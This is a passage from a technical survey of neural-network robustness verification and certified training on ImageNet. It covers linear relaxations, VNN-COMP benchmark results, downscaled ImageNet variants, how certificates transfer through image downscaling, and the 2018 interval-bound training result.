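A better bound tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. CROWN and DeepPoly, which different groups proposed at around the same time, do this with linear functions. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) describe the two methods as mathematically equivalent in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*.

These methods enclose each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the ends of its input range, so that

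ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is already linear and needs no approximation. The verifier then works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with the appropriate line until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that share an input cancel during this substitution. At (0.6, 0.2), the margin reduces to exactly 2x₂, which gives the true range of 0.1 to 0.7.

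At (0.4, 0.3), where one unit is undecided, the result is only approximate. There l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so the upper line is ⅔(t + 0.2), and

output ≥ x₁ + x₂ − ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) = ⅓x₁ + (5/3)x₂ − 0.133.

The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0.15. This is below the true minimum of 0.3 but is still enough to prove robustness. Intervals give a lower limit of exactly 0, which is not enough.

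Each undecided unit adds some of this slack, so linear bounds also loosen as networks grow. α,β-CROWN reduces the slack by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines with gradient ascent, then splits undecided units and includes the resulting constraints in the bound. This combination has become the leading approach in the competition because nearly all the work consists of matrix operations that run well on graphics processors.

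Memory is another obstacle. Interval bounds need two numbers per unit, so storing them for all 13.6 million ReLUs in VGG-16 takes about 110 megabytes at four bytes per number. A linear bound on a unit needs a coefficient for each earlier unit it depends on. VGG-16 has 3,211,264 units in its first convolutional layer and 100,352 in its last. Bounding every unit in the last layer in terms of the units in the first would take 322 billion coefficients, or about 1.3 terabytes. The machine used for α,β-CROWN in 2026 has a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

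A verifier can avoid this by handling a few units at a time, but that takes longer. It can also save computation and memory because each convolutional unit depends only on a patch of the image. The patches grow with every layer, and by the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 a patch measures 196×196 pixels, 77% of the image. The saving is therefore smallest in the deep layers, where the verifier has to substitute backwards through the most steps.

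### Beating 999 rival classes

An ImageNet certificate also requires a separate comparison with each of the 999 rival classes, and a single inconclusive one leaves the image uncertified.

Bounding each logit separately is fast but gives loose bounds on the differences between logits. Suppose two logits are 2h + 0.5 and 2h, where h is a hidden unit between 0 and 1. The first is always larger by 0.5, but the separate bounds of [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 2] allow it to be smaller by as much as 1.5. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction of logits with the last linear layer, which lets them bound the margin directly. With interval bounds, this adds little computation because only the last layer needs a separate calculation for each rival class.

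With linear relaxations, having more classes adds computation through the whole network, because each margin has its own coefficients and needs its own backward substitution. Each image needs 999 substitutions on ImageNet and nine on CIFAR-10. A verifier may be able to rule out most rival classes with a bound that is quick to compute and use the slower one only for the rest. Training repeats the computation for every image on every pass through the data, which limited the use of linear relaxations on ImageNet until researchers introduced loss fusion, which bounds the training loss without bounding each margin.

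More rival classes also mean more chances to fail. If each comparison succeeded independently with probability 99.9%, an image would pass all of nine comparisons 99.1% of the time, but all of 999 only 37% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, and most rivals are easy to rule out. For example, a network shown a photograph of a teapot gives every breed of dog a very low logit. The hard comparisons are between similar classes, and ImageNet has many of these, so even the true margins are often small.

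### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Using tighter bounds in certified training often results in fewer certified images. For a fixed network, a tighter bound certifies at least as many images as a looser one, but changing the bound used in training also changes the network.

Gowal and colleagues compared their interval-trained networks with methods that used tighter relaxations. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they lowered the best verified error rate for a single model from 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, they lowered it from 19.32% to 8.05%. They attributed these improvements to the networks adapting during training until the loose interval bound became fairly tight. Interval bounds are also fast to compute, which helped by letting them train larger networks and try more settings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of tightness.

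Jovanović and colleagues (2022) studied the effect more directly in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They proposed that two properties of a relaxation besides tightness influence training. The first is continuity. Training makes many small changes to the weights and relies on each one changing the loss only slightly, but some tight relaxations produce a loss that jumps.

In the usual version of CROWN, a small weight change can make a bound jump. For the lower line of an undecided ReLU, CROWN chooses slope 0 or slope 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. With an input range of [−0.3, 0.29], it chooses slope 0, and the unit's lower limit is 0. If a small weight change moves the range to [−0.3, 0.31], the slope switches to 1 and the lower limit drops to −0.3. The gradient just before the switch does not reflect this drop. An interval bound gives a lower limit of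 0 in both cases.

The second property is sensitivity, roughly how strongly and irregularly the bound responds to changes in the weights. Interval limits follow a simple rule at each layer, but in a linear relaxation the lines at one layer depend on the limits of earlier layers, and backward substitution multiplies these dependencies together. Jovanović and colleagues also tried modifying the relaxations, but improving one property often harmed another.

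Lee and colleagues (2021) reached a related conclusion in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, finding that the smoothness of the loss as a function of the weights matters as well as tightness. Their training method, designed to have both properties, performed reasonably well across a wide range of radii, while methods with only one did well in only part of that range. This is good evidence that the problem lies in optimisation rather than in tightness itself.

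De Palma and colleagues trained networks with losses that combine an attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, with an interval bound, which overestimates it. A single setting controls the mixture. The mixtures that best approximated the true worst-case loss did not necessarily train the best networks, so even a perfect estimate might not be the ideal training target. Many researchers now train with interval bounds and use a tighter verifier afterwards, as Kaulen did for the networks in the table above.

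### VGG-16 in the verification competition

The VGG-16 benchmark in VNN-COMP tests verifiers on an ImageNet-sized network that had only ordinary training. The network has 138 million parameters and takes all 150,528 colour values of an image as input. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, randomly chose images from different classes and the pixels in them that an attacker may change. The verifier must prove that no allowed change causes a misclassification.

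The benchmark has 18 instances, with a combined time limit of six hours, or an average of 20 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues describe the perturbations as ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. In the original 2022 set, they ranged from one pixel to just over 95,000 values. Müller and colleagues explain that a problem with reading the specification files ruled out changes to the whole image. The benchmark is still labeled 2022, so the current instances may have the same limit.

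Verification is much easier when only one pixel can change than when all of them can. In the first layer of VGG-16, whose filters are 3×3, one pixel affects only nine positions. Most units in the early layers therefore keep a fixed value, so there is no doubt about whether they are active. With so few free inputs, a verifier may also be able to compute the network's output exactly, one linear piece at a time. When every pixel can change, all positions are affected from the first layer onward.

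VGG-16 also contains max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values. In 2022, the developer of the verifier nnenum converted these layers to ReLUs. The larger of two numbers p and q is p + ReLU(q − p), so a group of four values takes three extra ReLUs, any of which may be undecided.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Five more tools entered the benchmark and solved none. One of them, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal verifier that runs an attack and then CROWN with optimised slopes, but never splits a unit.

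The times from two years earlier, reported in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, give an idea of the effort. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 in that competition.

| Instances (2024) | Time for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|
| 12 instances | 16.5 to 17.5 seconds each |
| 1 instance | 26 seconds |
| 1 instance | 361 seconds |
| 4 instances | 1,009 to 1,092 seconds each |

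nnenum proved 13 instances, PyRAT 10 and NeuralSAT 7, mostly ones that α,β-CROWN finished quickly. None of them solved any of the four that took α,β-CROWN longest. PyRAT and NeuralSAT have since improved considerably, while α,β-CROWN had no room to improve on this benchmark.

These are proofs about a full-resolution network, but solving all 18 instances does not amount to a certified accuracy of 100%. The instances allow changes to different sets of pixels, so they do not share a single ℓ∞ region, and the benchmark's description gives no perturbation size. Even if all 18 were ordinary certificates at one radius, they would cover 0.036% of the 50,000 validation images, less than the 0.1% that a constant classifier achieves.

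Computing time alone would not prevent a test on the whole validation set. At the average time of the four slowest instances, one machine would take about 600 days to test 50,000 images. The competition's machines cost around three dollars an hour in 2022, according to Müller and colleagues, so the total would be about $43,000. But this estimate assumes that the verifier would finish as quickly on an arbitrary image with every pixel free to change, and 18 selected instances are very weak evidence for that.

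Vision transformers, a newer family of image classifiers, are so hard to verify that the α,β-CROWN team used only small networks in the transformer benchmark it proposed for the competition. The networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify CIFAR-10 images with clean accuracies of about 60% and 62%.

Better verifiers would also not be enough for a network like VGG-16, because ordinary training leaves adversarial examples close to many images.

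## What downscaled ImageNet tasks keep and what they remove

Because certified training is so expensive at full size, researchers often reduce ImageNet by shrinking the photographs, dropping classes, or both.

### ImageNet64x64 and its smaller variants

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR Datasets*, shrank every photograph to 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 pixels and kept all the classes, images and labels. They squeezed each photograph into a square, which changes its proportions. The three versions take up 16, 4 and 1 gigabytes, compared with 145 for the original.

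"A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets" compared six methods of shrinking images by training a small network on the shrunken images. Five did about equally well. Nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies one original pixel and ignores those around it, did worst. All remaining experiments used the box method, which averages the original pixels that each new pixel covers.

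The networks were Wide ResNets, a variant of ResNet with more filters per layer. The table pairs networks with similar numbers of parameters, though the networks for larger images have more layers. The times are for training on a single Titan X graphics processor.

| Image size | Parameters | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 8.9 million | 40.06% | 2.7 days |
| 32×32 | 9.5 million | 54.64% | 4.9 days |
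| 64×64 | 6.2 million | 60.45% | 6.4 days |
| 32×32 | 37.1 million | 59.04% | 13.8 days |
| 64×64 | 37.6 million | 67.66% | 22 days |

The larger network trained on 32×32 images roughly matched AlexNet, a pioneering 2012 network that reached 59.3% accuracy on full-size photographs with about 50 times as many pixels. The smaller network trained on 64×64 images was more accurate than the larger 32×32 one and took less than half as long to train, so shrinking the images is not always the best way to save time.

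Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tested whether settings tuned on small images work on larger ones. The best range for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed similar across image sizes and network widths, although somewhat larger values worked better for wider networks. They suggested that findings from small networks and images, which can take as little as a hundredth of the computation, may transfer to large ones.

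They called these experiments preliminary. Their plotted results for 64×64 images use a single learning rate, so the comparison rests mainly on the two smaller sizes. They trained no network on full-size photographs and did not study robustness. Certified training also has settings that ordinary training lacks, such as how quickly to increase the radius. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) offers a little support from certified training, because its networks used the same learning rate on 32×32, 64×64 and 224×224 images. That rate worked at each size, but a different one might have worked better.

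### Tiny ImageNet and subsets of classes

Tiny ImageNet reduces both image size and the number of classes. It has 200 classes of 64×64-pixel images, with 500 training images and 50 validation images per class. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), which compares certified training methods under equal conditions, reports 47.96% accuracy for an ordinary seven-layer network.

Other researchers keep the photographs at full size and use fewer classes. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) drew 400 classes at random to save computation when comparing network sizes. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (2019) describes a 200-class set modelled on Tiny ImageNet but with 224×224 images, 450 per class for training and 50 for validation. The set's test images come from ImageNet's validation set. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training,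 uses 100 classes.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Input values | Chance | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 150,528 | 0.1% | 78.57% |
| ImageNet64x64 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 12,288 | 0.1% | 67.66% |
| ImageNet32x32 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 3,072 | 0.1% | 59.04% |
| ImageNet16x16 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 768 | 0.1% | 40.06% |
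| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 12,288 | 0.5% | 47.96% |
| Random 400 classes, full size | 400 | about 512,000 | 20,000 | 150,528 | 0.25% | at least 78.57% on average |

The accuracies come from different networks, so they only roughly indicate how hard the tasks are. Tiny ImageNet looks harder than ImageNet64x64 because its accuracy comes from a much smaller network, trained on a thirteenth as many images. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained an ordinary network with 8 million parameters for comparison, and it reached 51.16% accuracy on all 1,000 classes at 64×64.

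The last entry in the table follows from dropping the logits of the 600 missing classes from a network trained on all 1,000. Every image from the remaining classes that the network classified correctly is still classified correctly, because the true class still has the highest logit. The network's accuracy, averaged over random choices of classes, therefore cannot fall.

A proof that the true class scores higher than the other 999 also covers the 399 that remain in a 400-class subset, so certified accuracy on a random subset is on average at least as high as on the full task. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, a billion-parameter network by Hu and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 30.0% on 400 classes, compared with 21.1% for the same design on all 1,000.

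Random subsets also remove many of the hardest comparisons. When 400 classes remain, the probability that a remaining class is still accompanied by the class most easily confused with it is 399/999, or about 40%. With 100 classes, the probability is about 10%, and on average only 12 of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds remain.

### Which difficulties shrink

Shrinking the photographs leaves the class list and the number of training images unchanged. Going from 224×224 to 64×64 reduces both the number of input values and the number of units in a convolutional layer by a factor of 12.25. The network that Gowal and colleagues certified at 64×64 had 1.8 million hidden units, and the same layers applied to 224×224 images would have more than 20 million. Computing bounds for the smaller images takes correspondingly less memory.

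Dropping classes, by contrast, reduces the number of training images and the number of other classes to rule out, but each image still needs as much memory. *SORA* used batches of only 32 images in its 100-class experiments so that the larger images would fit in memory.

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* used one graphics processor and 800 passes through the data to train on Tiny ImageNet, and eight processors and 400 passes to train on full ImageNet. The full run processed about 78 times as many colour values in total. Each image was 12.25 times as large and there were 12.8 times as many training images, but the run made half as many passes. Shrinking all of ImageNet to 64×64 would reduce the data only by the factor of 12.25.

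Downscaling images leaves the number of rival classes unchanged. Without loss fusion, CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bounds with linear relaxations, requires more computation by a factor proportional to the number of classes (*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, 2021). According to Mao and colleagues, this version cannot scale even to the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

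*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tests fairly directly how having more classes affects accuracy. De Palma trained the same seven-layer architecture on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet64x64, with the same input size and the same ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy, adversarial training |
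|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.86% | 27.61% | 47.18% |
| ImageNet64x64 | 28.62% | 14.12% | 40.30% |

The first two columns of results are averages over six training runs, and the last is from one network per dataset. Certified accuracy roughly halved when the number of classes rose from 200 to 1,000. The adversarially trained network lost only 7 points of clean accuracy, while the certified networks lost 15, so the harder task explains only part of the drop. Gowal and colleagues suspected that interval training strongly limits how much a network can learn, which would matter more with more classes.

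Whether fine distinctions survive shrinking depends on the classes. The shrunken dataset keeps separate labels for all 120 dog breeds, but some of the markings that distinguish them may be smaller than a pixel. On 32×32 images, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the true class was among a network's five highest logits for every trolleybus in the validation set, 88% of sloth bears and 26% of plastic bags.

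### Carrying a certificate to the full-size photograph

A classifier for small images can also classify large ones if software shrinks each image first. Any certificate for the small image then implies one for the original, with a radius that depends on how much the shrinking step can enlarge a perturbation.

Suppose each value i of the small image is a weighted average of the original values j, with weights a_ij that are non-negative and sum to one. A perturbation δ of the photograph changes the small image by

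(Aδ)_i = Σ_j a_ij δ_j.

If every δ_j is at most ε in absolute value, so is any average of them. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε at 64×64 is therefore also an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε for the original photograph. The radius does not grow, because an attacker who moves every original value by ε in the same direction also moves every average by ε.

For the ℓ2 norm, the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. Adding this up over the small image gives

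‖Aδ‖₂² ≤ Σ_i Σ_j a_ij δ_j² = Σ_j δ_j² · (Σ_i a_ij) ≤ c · ‖δ‖₂²,

where c is the largest total weight that any original value has across the small image. When the software averages k×k blocks, each original value contributes to one average with weight 1/k², so c = 1/k² and

‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / k.

The ℓ2 radius therefore grows by a factor of k. A certificate of 0.1 at 64×64 becomes one of 0.4 at 256×256, where the blocks are 4×4. The factor k is exact in the worst case, when the attacker changes all the values in a block by the same amount. Averaging shrinks other perturbations more, and completely removes a fine checkerboard pattern that averages to zero in each block.

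The argument also works when the sizes do not divide evenly, provided each original pixel has the same total weight. The factor is the square root of the ratio of the two pixel counts. It is 3.5 for a 224×224 image reduced to 64×64, and about 6.8 for a 500×375 photograph resized to 64×64. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 1 on 224×224 images thus requires certifying a radius of only 0.29 at 64×64.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made a similar argument in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), to address the concern that a fixed ℓ2 radius is less impressive on a larger image. Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the random noise that smoothing adds, so a large image remains recognisable under more noise. More noise allows a larger certified radius. In their example, a hummingbird is easy to recognise in a large noisy picture but not in a small one with the same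 noise.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) calls this an artificial scenario, because people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that cannot be done accurately at low resolution. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) also warns that averaging pixels reduces accuracy. For ImageNet the objection is only partly right, because a network can still classify about two-thirds of the photographs correctly at 64×64.

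Enlarging small images shows how the ℓ2 radius scales with image size when the detail stays the same. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64. The noise and the ℓ2 training radius grew in proportion to the side length, with radii of 0.435, 0.6525 and 0.87 for the three sizes. Dividing each radius by the square root of the number of pixel values in the image gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255 at all three sizes.

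### Rounding and negative weights

The derivation assumes that the software passes exact averages to the network. But ImageNet64x64 uses about one byte per colour value, so its averages have been rounded to whole grey levels.

Rounding preserves an ℓ∞ radius of a whole number of levels, provided the software always rounds halves in the same direction. For example, two averages that differ by at most one level still differ by at most one after rounding. Some programs instead round halves to the nearest even number, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes 2, and a difference of one level grows to two.

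An ℓ2 certificate loses more. If an 8-bit photograph is downscaled by averaging 4×4 blocks, changing one of the 16 values in a block by one level moves the average by only a sixteenth of a level, but this can push it over a rounding threshold and change the small image by a full level. In the worst case, the change has the same ℓ2 norm in the small image as in the original, so a radius of 0.1 at 64×64 guarantees only 0.1 at 256×256, not 0.4. An attacker who can submit fractional values may need an even smaller change, because some averages lie exactly on a threshold.

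Leaving out the rounding step avoids this, but then the network receives a different image from the one the verifier checked. Each value may differ by up to half a level, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 1/255 for the rounded image guarantees robustness only within half a level of the exact averages. In the ℓ2 norm, uniformly distributed rounding errors at 64×64 have a norm of about 0.125, so a certificate of radius 0.1 might not include the unrounded image. Verifying the unrounded images removes this mismatch.

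Some downscaling filters, including bicubic and Lanczos, sharpen the image by giving some pixels negative weights. An attacker can raise the pixels with positive weights and lower those with negative weights, so the ℓ∞ change can grow by a factor equal to the sum of the absolute weights. For one common bicubic filter, this factor is about 1.17 in each direction and 1.36 in two dimensions, so an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 on the downscaled image corresponds to about 0.73/255 on the original. Nearest-neighbour sampling preserves the ℓ∞ radius because it has no negative weights, but it doesn't increase the ℓ2 radius because an attacker can confine the changes to the pixels it copies.

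### Lost detail and claims about large models

Gowal and colleagues obtained 6.13% certified accuracy on images that they had shrunk to 64×64 by area averaging. If the shrinking step counts as part of the classifier, the result therefore applies to the full-size photographs at the same ℓ∞ radius, subject to the conditions on rounding. They also cropped the small images, but the result still applies because cropping only discards part of the perturbation.

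At a given ℓ∞ radius, the best possible robust accuracy is therefore at least as high at full size as at 64×64. A full-size classifier can shrink the photograph first, or it can use the detail that shrinking would remove. Losing this detail is the main drawback of working with small images. If two photographs differ only in a pattern that shrinking averages out, their small versions are identical and no classifier can tell them apart.

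Downscaling seems to cause a moderate loss of accuracy in ordinary networks. The best accuracy in the table is 67.66% at 64×64 and 78.57% at full size, although the networks differ in design and the full-size result averages over ten crops. De Palma's certified networks reached 28.62% clean accuracy on ImageNet64x64, nearly 40 points below an ordinary network on the same images, so low resolution is not their main limitation.

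A downscaled result is not evidence that the same training method would work on a network that takes all 150,528 values directly. Such a network has many more units to bound, and the computation may not fit in memory. Even at 64×64, the experiments in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used a coarser final convolutional layer for Tiny ImageNet to reduce computation. A full-size network would also have to achieve its ℓ2 radius without the factor of 3.5 that comes from the averaging step.

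A certified result on downscaled ImageNet does not show that an existing large model trained on full-size photographs is robust, or that a verifier could certify it, because the proof covers only the small network and the downscaling step in front of it. A ranking of training methods at 64×64 is also weak evidence about their ranking at full size, because a method whose bounds loosen quickly with depth may do well on a seven-layer network and fail on a much deeper one.

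## The 2018 interval-bound result on 64×64 ImageNet

In October 2018, a group at DeepMind reported the first certified accuracy above chance on downscaled ImageNet. They used interval bounds to train a network on 64×64 images, and certified 6.13% of 10,000 validation images at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) is the peer-reviewed version, with the same method and ImageNet result. The group described the network as the first provably robust model on ImageNet, although there is a competing claim for a noise-based method.

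Other groups had already trained networks with interval arithmetic and concluded that good certificates required tighter relaxations. Gowal and colleagues found that using intervals directly made training unstable, but they kept the loose bounds and changed the training procedure.

### Training on worst-case logits

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For an image with logits z and true class y, this is

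ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^(z_i − z_y)).

The loss depends only on how far each rival's logit lies above or below the true one. Interval training applies the same formula to the worst differences that the bounds allow. For each training image, it takes four steps:

1. Give every colour value the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. Propagate these intervals through all layers except the last, with the centre and half-width rules.
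3. Compute an upper limit on z_i − z_y for every rival class i.
4. Put these limits into the loss in place of the actual differences.

The resulting loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss on any image within the radius, because the loss increases with each difference and no difference can exceed its limit. If all the limits are negative, the true class has the highest score everywhere within the radius, which certifies the image. Training therefore directly optimizes the limits that the verifier later checks.

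For step 3, Gowal and colleagues merged the last linear layer with the subtraction of logits, which avoids the slack of bounding each logit separately. Suppose the hidden units just before that layer have centres μ and half-widths r, and class i has weights w_i and constant b_i. The difference between two logits is then a single linear function of the hidden units, with upper limit

(w_i − w_y)·μ + |w_i − w_y|·r + b_i − b_y.

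Bounding the logits separately would replace |w_i − w_y| with |w_i| + |w_y|. If a hidden unit has weight 3 for the rival class and 2 for the true class, separate bounds multiply its half-width by 5, while the merged bound multiplies it by 1. If the weights are 3 and −2, both methods multiply it by 5. Merging therefore gives a tighter bound when hidden units move both logits in the same direction.

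The full training loss mixes the ordinary and the worst-case loss:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y),

where ẑ stands for the worst-case logits, whose differences are the limits from step 3, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an image has two rival classes whose logits are 1.0 and 1.5 below the true one, and the bounds guarantee that they stay at least 0.1 and 0.3 below it. The ordinary loss is 0.46, the worst-case loss is 0.97, and with κ = 0.5 the training loss is 0.72. The image already has a certificate, but training continues to push the rivals down.

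This pressure is much stronger with 1,000 classes. If the logits of the other 999 classes were all guaranteed to stay at least 0.1 below that of the true class, the image would be certified, but its worst-case loss would still be 6.81. That is only slightly better than the loss of 6.91 for a network that gives every class the same logit.

### Raising the radius gradually

At the start of training, interval bounds on a large network are far too wide to be useful. In a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters over 160 channels, each unit adds up 1,440 inputs. With a common choice of random starting weights, positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the signals from a real image stay about the same size from layer to layer. The intervals' half-widths can't cancel, however, so such a layer multiplies them by about 43. A ReLU then cuts off the negative half of most wide intervals, reducing the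 factor to about 21. Five such layers with ReLUs widen the intervals by a factor of more than four million.

Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and raised it slowly to the target radius, so that the network could adjust its weights before the bounds became unmanageable. At ε = 0 the intervals have no width, so the two parts of the loss are equal and training is ordinary. They also started with κ = 1 and lowered it to 0.5, which gave higher clean accuracy. The ImageNet run had 200,000 training steps.

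| Training step | Share of target radius | κ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | 0% | 1 | 0.001 |
| 60,000 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.001 |
| 110,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| from 120,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| from 180,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.00001 |

Without the gradual increase in ε, training failed, and the best accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 was 11.35%. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 are ones, so the network was almost certainly labelling every image "one". Shrinking all the weights towards zero is an easy way to narrow the intervals, but it leaves a classifier that gives the same label to every image.

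According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), training is sensitive to the schedule's settings, and finding a schedule for a new dataset can require extensive experiments. Gowal and colleagues had some evidence for calling their method stable. When they trained their large MNIST network ten times for a radius of 0.4, the middle half of the verified error rates lay between 16.00% and 16.74%. But those runs all used a schedule that already worked, so they don't show how much effort it takes to find one.

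### How the network makes loose bounds tight

During training, wide intervals raise the loss, so weights that widen them without doing much for the classification tend to shrink.

The small network from the discussion of interval bounds shows how this can happen. Give x₁ an adjustable weight a, so that the output is

ReLU(a·x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(a·x₁ − x₂).

The original network has a = 1. Within radius 0.15 of the input (0.6, 0.2), its output never falls below 0.1, but the interval calculation gives a lower limit of −0.2, which is too low to certify the input. As a decreases, the interval limit rises steadily, reaching 0.08 at a = 1/15. At that value, the second unit's input is never positive, so the unit outputs zero throughout the region. With only one unit still active, there is no correlation between units for the interval calculation to ignore, so the limit of 0.08 is exact.

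The new network has a certificate, unlike the old one, although its true smallest output has fallen from 0.1 to 0.08 and its output at the unaltered input from 0.4 to 0.24. Training with interval bounds thus gives up some of the network's real margin to obtain a margin that can be proved with intervals.

Something similar seems to happen in real networks. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most ReLUs become dead during verifiably robust training, meaning that they output zero, and proposes a different activation function to avoid this. Gowal and colleagues found that most of the first-layer filter weights in their interval-trained networks were close to zero. They took this as evidence that interval training limits what a network can learn, and as a reason to prefer larger networks. But the bounds of larger networks are more likely to explode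 early in training, so they suggested using tighter, slower relaxations in the early stages.

They also plotted how the bounds tightened as a small network trained. The network had two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, and they trained it on 13 random points in a square. They sampled the area around one point densely to draw the set of outputs the network produced there, and compared this set with the box given by the interval bounds. The box was far too large at first but fitted much more closely by the end.

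A more demanding test compares the accuracy certified by intervals alone with the accuracy certified by an exact solver on the same trained networks. SVHN, the third dataset in this comparison, consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Certified by intervals | Certified by exact solver | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% | 0.69 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% | 0.05 |
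| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% | 0.16 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% | 0.48 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% | 1.75 |

In most cases, intervals certified nearly every image that the solver did. Gowal and colleagues found this surprising, given how poor the same bounds are on ordinary networks. The agreement was weaker on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where intervals missed about one in eight of the images that the solver certified. This may be because a small radius gives narrow intervals, so training does less to tighten the network's bounds. If so, the agreement may also be weaker on ImageNet, where the radius was only 1/255.

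### What each component contributed

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the merged last layer, Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks of three sizes for a radius of 0.4. All the networks used the gradual increase in ε. The baseline bounded the logits separately and used an older loss based on the softplus function, log(1 + e^t), instead of cross-entropy. The table gives the median certified accuracy of ten runs, converted from error rates.

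| Training | Small (8,300 hidden units) | Medium (47,000) | Large (230,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.91% | 79.76% | 81.68% |
| Merged last layer | 73.79% | 80.04% | 81.97% |
| Cross-entropy | 74.33% | 81.90% | 83.61% |
| Both | 75.06% | 81.98% | 83.67% |

Cross-entropy helped at every size. Merging added almost four points to the small network's baseline, but with cross-entropy it added only 0.73 points to the small network and less than 0.1 to the larger ones. Larger networks are apparently flexible enough to make their separate bounds tight without merging.

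These experiments provide little evidence about the value of merging on ImageNet. Many ImageNet classes are so similar that their logits probably depend on the same hidden units in the same way, which is when merging is most useful. The increase in ε mattered more than either of the other components, because no network trained at all without it.

### The ImageNet network and its training

Gowal and colleagues used images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and shrank them to 64×64 by area averaging. They trained on random 56×56 crops, some flipped left to right, and tested on the central 56×56 square of each image, so the network received 9,408 colour values per image.

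Their network was a WideResNet-10-10, which is ten layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. It had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many hidden units as their largest network for the smaller datasets. In the standard layout, more than half of the hidden units are in the first block, which twice computes 160 features at each of the 56×56 positions. They described the network as the largest that anyone had verified with non-vacuous bounds.

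Training ran for 160 passes through the data, in batches of 1,024 images, on 32 of Google's tensor processing units. A run of this size was feasible because interval bounds take little computation. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval training and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. A competing method by Wong and colleagues, based on linear relaxations, took two minutes.

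Wong and colleagues' method was better at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they had certified 53.89% of the images, compared with 50.02% for interval training, and this was the only setting in which their method clearly won. It might also have done better on ImageNet at 1/255. But Gowal and colleagues could not run it on anything larger than their medium network, which had 47,000 hidden units, and the ImageNet network had almost 40 times as many.

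The ImageNet run may also have been too short. In the peer-reviewed version, training on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 passes with large batches gave a verified error of 67.96% at radius 8/255, while 350 passes with small batches gave 71.70%. The ImageNet run lasted 160 passes. Each pass involved many more steps than a pass over CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, but nobody tested whether longer training would have helped.

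### 6.13% certified accuracy

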